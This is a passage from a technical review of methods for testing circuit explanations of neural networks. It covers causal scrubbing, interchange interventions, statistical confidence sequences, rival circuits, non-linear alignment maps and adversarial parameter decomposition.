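|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two checks | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 69% |
| With the opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% | 77% |
| With details of how the heads do the checks | 1.22 | 72% | 82% | 54% |
| Random baseline | 4.30 | 0% | 61% | 0% |

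The loss percentages make the hypotheses look better than they are. About 26 percent of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 0.26 would have a loss of about 0.57. By this measure it would recover 87 percent, nearly as much as the first hypothesis. Chan and colleagues chose a baseline with a higher loss because they wanted to explain the guesses the network actually makes, and a network that is confidently wrong has a very high loss. Accuracy is a clearer measure here. Always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 percent of the time, and the two-check hypothesis does better than that, so it does preserve information about the strings.

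The most detailed hypothesis combines values from as many as 51 different strings in one run. Unusual combinations of ordinary values (activation shift) could explain some of the fall to 72 percent, but Chan and colleagues also found gaps in the hypothesis itself. For example, they had assumed that one first-layer head attends only to the current and later positions, but it also attends a little to earlier ones. Correcting this assumption raised the score from 77 to 84 percent in the experiment that isolated this part of the account.

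One of Chan and colleagues' more specific hypotheses was that the same first-layer head writes the proportion of opening parentheses along a single direction in its output. To test this, they split the output into the value the hypothesis predicts and a remainder, then replaced the remainder with one from an unrelated string. The score for that part of the account stayed at 88 percent. The network still performed well without everything in the head's output that the hypothesis did not describe, which is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than if it had performed well without an arbitrary component.

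### Ways for a wrong hypothesis to score well

A vague hypothesis passes easily because it allows few changes. The hypothesis that the network computes whether the string is balanced scores 100 percent on the parenthesis checker, since it permits only swaps of the final output between strings with the same label. Chan and colleagues say they would prefer the more specific of two equally successful hypotheses, but they have no settled way to measure specificity. They tentatively suggest a budget for how far a hypothesis may restrict the random replacements. Until such a measure exists, it's safer to compare scores only between hypotheses that are about equally detailed.

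Errors can also cancel in the average. In an example from Chan and colleagues, an induction head adds 10 to the right token's logit, an opposing head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. An account that includes only the induction head gets the total exactly right but misses the other two mechanisms. Chan and colleagues expect exact cancellation to be rare, especially when the test measures loss on the kind of data the network was trained on, because training should have removed components that only do harm. But heads and other components that suppress or offset the contributions of others are common enough in language models that partial cancellation is a realistic concern on narrower tasks.

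A related problem occurred in the parenthesis experiments. Chan and colleagues divided the input to one head into separate terms and drew each from a different string. This made the hypothesis more specific, which should have made it harder to satisfy, but the score rose from 77 to 84 percent. The score rose because mixing the terms diluted evidence of imbalance that the hypothesis left out. Chan and colleagues don't accept the improvement as legitimate.

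Redundancy can also hide a mistake, although resampling exposes some mistakes that zeroing misses. If x1 and x2 were always equal in the digit example, setting x2 to zero would leave every answer correct, but replacing it with its value from a random input would change half of the "no" answers to "yes". Chan and colleagues use a similar example, in which a component has a backup, to argue for resampling.

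Suppose three parts of a network carry the same signal, equally often yes or no, and the network follows the majority. A hypothesis that one part is irrelevant still scores 100 percent, because the other two form a majority without it. If the hypothesis is that two parts are irrelevant, the score depends on how the researcher replaces their values. Values taken from the same random input always agree, so they form the majority and accuracy falls to the baseline of 50 percent. If each value comes from a different random input, accuracy is 75 percent and the hypothesis recovers half of the performance. Causal scrubbing uses one random input for all the supposedly irrelevant parts that feed into the same step, which makes this mistake easier to detect.

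As a general remedy, Chan and colleagues proposed letting a critic add details to a hypothesis and checking whether its score changes. In the logit example, adding the opposing head lowers the predicted total from 10 to 7, which reveals the omission. Chan and colleagues had not worked out how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network into incompatible parts.

A few months after Redwood Research published the method, one of its authors commented that they had been wrong to think they knew what the percentage scores meant. A score of 95 percent would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but a score around 50 percent might reflect minor omissions or a serious misunderstanding. The author proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the network. Unlike a score on familiar inputs, this would test a prediction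 about new behaviour.

### Predicting when the answer should change

Causal scrubbing makes only the swaps that should preserve the network's behaviour if the hypothesis is correct. A reader of the original post asked whether researchers could also make changes that should alter that behaviour. The reply was that such changes might be useful, but could push the network so far from its normal states that even a correct hypothesis would fail the test.

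Researchers who study causal abstraction do make such changes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a network. Roughly, changing a variable in the simple model and making the corresponding change in the network should have matching effects. In an interchange intervention, the researcher sets a variable in the simple model and the corresponding part of the network to the values they would have on another input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the simple model and the network give the same answer.

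In the digit example, suppose the network is running on (7, 2, 0) and the researcher replaces A's output with its value on (1, 3, 8). Neither check then succeeds, so the answer should change from yes to no. If the network is running on (7, 8, 0) instead, the same replacement should leave the answer at yes, because x2 still exceeds 4. A correct account has to predict both results.

This is a stronger test than constancy alone because a part that does nothing passes any test of constancy. Suppose an account includes a third check, whether x3 exceeds 4, and doesn't specify how the network combines the three checks. Causal scrubbing would replace x3 only with digits on the same side of 4. The network ignores x3, so the false claim that it checks x3 would score 100 percent.

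An interchange intervention requires a rule for combining the checks. If the rule is that any successful check gives a yes, the account is wrong whenever x1 and x2 are both 4 or less and the new x3 exceeds 4. This happens in one case in eight, so the accuracy for swaps of x3 is 87.5 percent. The accuracy still looks high because most of the swaps don't test the false claim. But whenever the account predicts that a new x3 will change the network's answer, the answer stays the same. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the swaps that the account predicts will change the answer.

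Predicting only changes is not enough either, because an intervention can produce the expected new answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use, as the planted pathways in GPT-2 and other models showed. A part that can force the answer to change may fail the test when the account predicts that the answer will stay the same, just as an idle part fails when the account predicts a change. An account that gets both kinds of prediction right has fewer plausible alternatives, so by the law of likelihood its success is stronger evidence.

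Interchange interventions also have limits. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers must first decide which parts of the network to match with which variables, and may miss the real structure if they choose badly. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, found that each method they examined accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Causal scrubbing is stricter than interchange interventions in one respect. If two later parts read the same head's output, causal scrubbing can give each a value from a different input, while an ordinary interchange intervention gives both the same value. Using both methods would therefore test more of an account than using either alone.

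### How certain is the score?

The earlier calculation that 738 trials are enough to estimate a score to within 0.05 assumes that the researcher fixes the number of trials in advance. But researchers often check the score as they run trials and stop when it looks convincing, which makes the reported score likely to be too high.

Asiaee addresses this with confidence sequences. These give an interval after every trial, with at least a 95 percent chance that all the intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version spreads the 5 percent risk of error over all possible trials. For a score between 0 and 1, the margin after n trials is

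√(ln(2/δ_n) / 2n), where δ_n = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

After 1,000 trials the margin is 0.095, compared with 0.043 if the researcher had committed to 1,000 trials from the start.

A second version gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. It tests each proposed value for the average with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets against that value. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 percent. The method therefore rejects any value for which the money reaches 20 units. In tests on GPT-2 small, this version reduced the margin after 2,000 trials from about 0.070 to about 0.005.

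Asiaee also tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each trial took two images and swapped some of the hidden units' values between them, in both the original and the simplified network, then checked whether the two networks still agreed. One simplified network kept half of the 512 units in a hidden layer. It agreed with the original 99.0 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, and 68.9 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent. At the 10 percent chance, 64 trials were enough to establish agreement of at least 90 percent. At the 50 percent chance, none of the 12 simplified networks came close to 90 percent agreement.

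Researchers often test mostly the kinds of swap that seem likely to fail. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the results. If one kind of swap appears three times as often as in the stated distribution, each of its results counts a third as much. Testing this way can reveal failures sooner, but in one test it doubled the number of trials needed to confirm a good score. Researchers who pick the best of several hypotheses also need a stricter standard, because one may come first by luck. A simple correction for ten candidates is to allow each a tenth of the total risk of error. These guarantees require scores with fixed limits, so researchers using causal scrubbing would have to measure accuracy or cap the loss.

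Statistical tests can also check whether a proposed circuit contains unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports that two published circuits approximated their models about as well with 20 percent of their connections removed. Measuring a circuit's performance precisely would not have revealed this by itself.

Asiaee's results for GPT-2 small show the same limitation. The task was again to complete a sentence with the right name. Asiaee ran the model on an altered prompt, restored a circuit's heads to their values from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original behaviour returned. A circuit of three heads recovered 96.4 percent on average, and one of 13 heads recovered 97.2 percent. Both passed a test for at least 95 percent recovery, after 840 and 357 trials respectively, so passing the test does not show which account is correct.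 Asiaee stresses that the method measures a chosen score reliably but cannot establish that an explanation has the right causal structure.

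## Can rival accounts survive the same interventions?

Asiaee's two circuits for GPT-2 small were different accounts that passed the same test. Nobody can count how many other accounts would pass in a large model, but researchers can search for them almost completely in a small enough network.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three units each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

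They first ran every possible circuit in the network by itself, with all other units and connections removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the units of each circuit as logic gates in every way that fitted their activations, which gave an average of 536 labellings per circuit and about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. They looked for groups of units that could carry each algorithm's intermediate steps, and tested the match with interchange interventions. Both algorithms passed with perfect accuracy, in 159 different placements.

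As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on more logic gates at once lowered the count, but only up to about four gates.

XOR is an unusually easy test to pass because it has only four possible inputs. The 85 circuits also include some that differ by a single harmless connection, so many are probably close variants. But the same problem appeared in a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers, which had three units each, contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

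### Alignment maps that can fit anything

DAS matches an algorithm's variables to straight directions in activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied more general alignment maps, which are reversible functions that rewrite a layer's activations as a new set of variables. They prove that if these maps can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

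- the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations still identify the input, so a complicated enough map can perform the algorithm's whole calculation itself. The map can then produce activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The match comes from the map's complexity and doesn't require the algorithm and the network to be similar.

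In experiments that went further than the theorem, Sutter and colleagues also found successful maps for networks that couldn't do the task. They tested Pythia models with random weights against an algorithm for the name-completion task that has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a small reversible network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent on held-out examples. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to that accuracy only once the model was fully trained. Success with a linear map was therefore some evidence about what the model had learned, unlike success with the flexible map, which was equally likely for a model that had learned nothing.

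The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher can find it from limited data. In another task, even the flexible map scored only about 50 percent for one of three algorithms, probably because it was still too small. The theorem doesn't apply if only linear maps are allowed, but linear maps could miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would at least show how much of a high score comes from the map.

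### Different circuits for the same task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits made up of connections between components, with every other connection set to zero. After finding one circuit for the name-completion task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. They shared only 96 connections, while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

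A circuit passes this test if it ranks the right name above the other name, so it can pass by using a shortcut. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of just three connections that is right 86.7 percent of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output. The head is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. In this circuit nothing feeds the head's queries or keys, so it attends to all positions equally. It therefore probably lowers the logit of a repeated name more than that of a name that appears once. In the sentence about Mary and John, where "John" appears twice, that favours "Mary". If so, the circuit gets the right answer by counting names, which isn't how the heads in Wang and colleagues' account find it.

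A stricter measure rules out some of these alternatives. With another search method, the two least similar circuits shared 6 percent of their combined connections when circuits only had to favour the right name, and 34 percent when they had to match the model's whole output distribution.

Removing a circuit can also be a weak test. Li and Subramani tested whether the same circuit appears across examples of a task (consistency) and whether removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does (specificity). They used six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the 10 percent of units with the highest estimated importance. They defined a task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of its examples. Each cell below gives results for two ways of estimating importance.

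| Units | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Removing a task's circuit usually did more damage than removing random components, so the circuit would pass an ordinary test of necessity, but the circuit for an unrelated task would pass the same test. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLPs. Removing a circuit of neurons mostly harmed its own task, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next.

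The circuit also depended heavily on the method used to find it. For heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Disjoint neurons that change the same answer

Yavuz tested a model on questions that require two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and overwrote each subset of them in turn with their values from a question about the first step alone, whose answer is "Simba". The answer flips if "Simba" then has a higher logit than "Scar".

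Yavuz wrote 20 questions and kept those for which a model could correctly answer both the question and its two steps. Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer, while the selected neurons usually did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest flipping subset | Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
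| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Two subsets are disjoint if they share no neuron. Disjoint subsets that each flip the answer need not be separate mechanisms, because they can also arise when the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 0.5 logits. If the lead is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and two groups of five can have no neuron in common. If the lead is 3, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven out of 12 must overlap, even though each neuron has the same effect as before.

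The data partly fit this explanation. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. This comparison is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing the results for Qwen. The 28 cases also include many of the same questions tested in different models.

Addition probably isn't the whole explanation. If effects add up, two disjoint subsets can each flip the answer only if the whole group lowers the lead by more than twice the lead. The median effect was 1.9 times the lead in Llama and 1.8 times in Gemma, yet most questions in both models had such subsets, so the neurons' effects must overlap somewhat. This is consistent with Yavuz's fits, in which subsets had on average only about 80 percent of the effect predicted by adding up the effects of single neurons.

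These are pilot results, with at most 11 questions per model. Yavuz chose neurons mainly for their individual effects and so may have missed some that matter only together. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from logits, without checking what the model would write. Inserting values from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect is disruption that doesn't depend on inserting "Simba".

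### Rivals or parts of one mechanism?

Two accounts are rivals if they predict different results for some intervention. If A and B feed an OR gate, "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" are incomplete versions of the same account rather than rivals. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if a network contains two working copies of an algorithm, both placements are correct, so their count overstates the number of real conflicts.

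Conflicting labels for one unit are harder to reconcile. Swapping the unit's activations for the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) should not change the output if the unit signals "a or b", but could change it if the unit signals "a and b", so an intervention could rule out one of the labels. In the search that began with circuits, Méloux and colleagues checked labels only against activations on ordinary inputs, so interventions might have eliminated many of the 45,500.

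Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are not backups like GPT-2's backup heads, because all the circuits are active when the model runs normally. One of their measurements helps test this. If the two circuits were independent copies, removing the first should leave the second almost intact, with 1,193 of its 1,289 connections. But when the first was removed, the model's accuracy fell to 46 percent, about chance level.

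A single sum could explain all of these results. Suppose the first circuit adds 3 logits to the right name's lead, the second adds 3, and everything else subtracts 3. The lead is 3 in the intact model and 3 for either circuit by itself. Without the first circuit the lead is 0, and the model can only guess. Each circuit is a partial description of one mechanism, and both leave out the part that opposes the right answer. Chen and colleagues give a similar but more general explanation. A model's connections form so many subsets that some with few connections in common will add up to nearly the same total, and when the lead is large, the remaining difference doesn't change the model's answer.

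This is only one possibility. The search favoured circuits whose removal breaks the model, and zeroing more than a thousand connections at once could also cause activation shift. Running a circuit alone shows that it can do the task, but the intact model may do it differently.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each is good enough for its purpose. An account of one of several redundant routes might be enough to predict the model's answers on familiar inputs, but it would be a poor guide for removing the behaviour, because the other routes would remain.

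### Requiring every combination of removals to be harmless

If too many accounts pass a test, researchers can make the test harder. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this with adversarial parameter decomposition. The method divides a network's weights into simple pieces and searches for the few needed on each input. Removing any combination of the others should then leave the output unchanged. Training adjusts the pieces but not the network's own weights, so the result is still an account of the original network.

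The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of pieces plus a remainder Δ:

W = u_1v_1ᵀ + u_2v_2ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the input points along the vector v and adds that amount of the vector u to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

A second network, which we can call the selector, gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then multiplies the piece by

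m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the piece stays. If g is 0, then m equals r, so the piece can stay, disappear or shrink. The remainder always has an importance of 0. Ideally, the network's output would stay nearly the same for every possible combination of r values.

Requiring the output to stay the same whichever of the unneeded pieces are removed is much stricter than requiring it only when all of them are removed together. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both count as unneeded under the weaker test, but removing either one alone changes the output, so both count as needed under the stricter test. Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, a decomposition with one made-up piece for each training text, built to reproduce the right output for that text only. Each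 piece gives the right output for its text if all the others are removed, but the decomposition doesn't show how the network computes its answers. The stricter test excludes it because pieces made for other texts would interfere if they stayed.

Nobody can try every combination, so training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output when an optimiser chooses r to do as much damage as it can | 0.5 |
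| Stochastic reconstruction | The same divergence when r is random | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Treating many pieces as important on the same input | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that are important on many inputs, which may combine unrelated jobs | 0.0001 |
| Remainder size | Weights that the pieces leave out, measured by mean squared error | 10,000,000 |

Random choices measure typical damage but can easily miss the worst case. Suppose the output changes only when ten particular pieces all have r below 0.1. A random choice would find that combination on average once in ten billion tries, while an optimiser can move towards it step by step. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversarial term, an adversary could make its output worse than random.

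The adversary also guards against the selector leaking the answer through its choice of pieces. The selector could do this because it reads the whole text, including the tokens the model has to predict, and it is large. Judging by its dimensions, it has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. But the adversary can put any unselected pieces back, so the answer can't depend on their absence.

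### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or about 2 percent, had an importance above zero at a given token.

| What runs | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
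| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Unneeded pieces scaled at random | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model reached 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training.

A new adversary then chose r, using the same choices for 128 texts at once. The damage depended on how many steps the adversary was given to improve those choices.

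| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave each of the 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model was therefore far worse than this uniform model, although the adversary had changed only the parts that the selector treated as unneeded. The decomposition is robust to random removals but clearly fails the full requirement.

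Training for robustness made the decomposition less dependent on the details of the test. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with transcoders, simpler networks trained to stand in for a model's MLPs. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on those activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received the output of the replaced layers before it. The decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both tests. These transcoders had learned to fit one version of the test, and a researcher who used only that version would have preferred them.

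### How much robustness is too much?

A test that uses a strong adversary can also reject a sensible decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues describe networks with more circuits than neurons, so the circuits must share neurons. Only a few circuits are active on any given input, but each inactive one adds a little noise to the output. This noise is harmless because it mostly cancels.

Suppose there are 400 inactive circuits, and each randomly adds or subtracts 0.05 from the right answer's lead, which is 3 logits.

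| Inactive circuits | Typical size of the total noise |
|---|---|
| All kept | 1.0 |
| All removed | 0 |
| Each scaled by a random amount | 0.6 |
| Only those that lower the lead kept | 10 |

The right answer stays ahead in the first three cases. In the last, the adversary keeps about 200 circuits that happen to lower its lead and removes the ones that would have cancelled their effect, so the answer changes. To pass this test, a decomposition would have to treat most of the 400 circuits as needed on every input, which would hide the useful fact that only a few are mainly responsible for the answer.

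Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit how closely the adversary can tailor its choices to a single text by making it use the same choices for the whole batch during evaluation. On another input, the noise from the same 200 circuits would add and subtract at random and typically total only 0.7. Shared choices do widespread damage mainly when the decomposition has a systematic flaw.

The failures at 160 and 320 steps are harder to dismiss because the adversary had to do damage across 128 texts with one set of choices. But with tens of thousands of pieces to choose from, it might still have found noise common to those texts. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect complete robustness, but they think a better decomposition could be much more robust than this one.

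They have no settled rule for how much robustness to require, but they suggest considering which removals someone would actually make, and on which inputs. For example, an engineer might remove the pieces that matter only for biology and expect the model to behave as before on other subjects. That set is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text. The relevant test would remove sets like this one and measure the effect on other subjects, without searching for the worst combination.

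Even with the adversary, the method doesn't produce the same decomposition every time. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and matched each piece to the most similar piece from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces and 1 for identical ones. The vectors u and v matched better when compared separately, at 0.48 and 0.52. They suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. They would like different runs to produce the same pieces, but consider it more important that the pieces reflect what the network computes.
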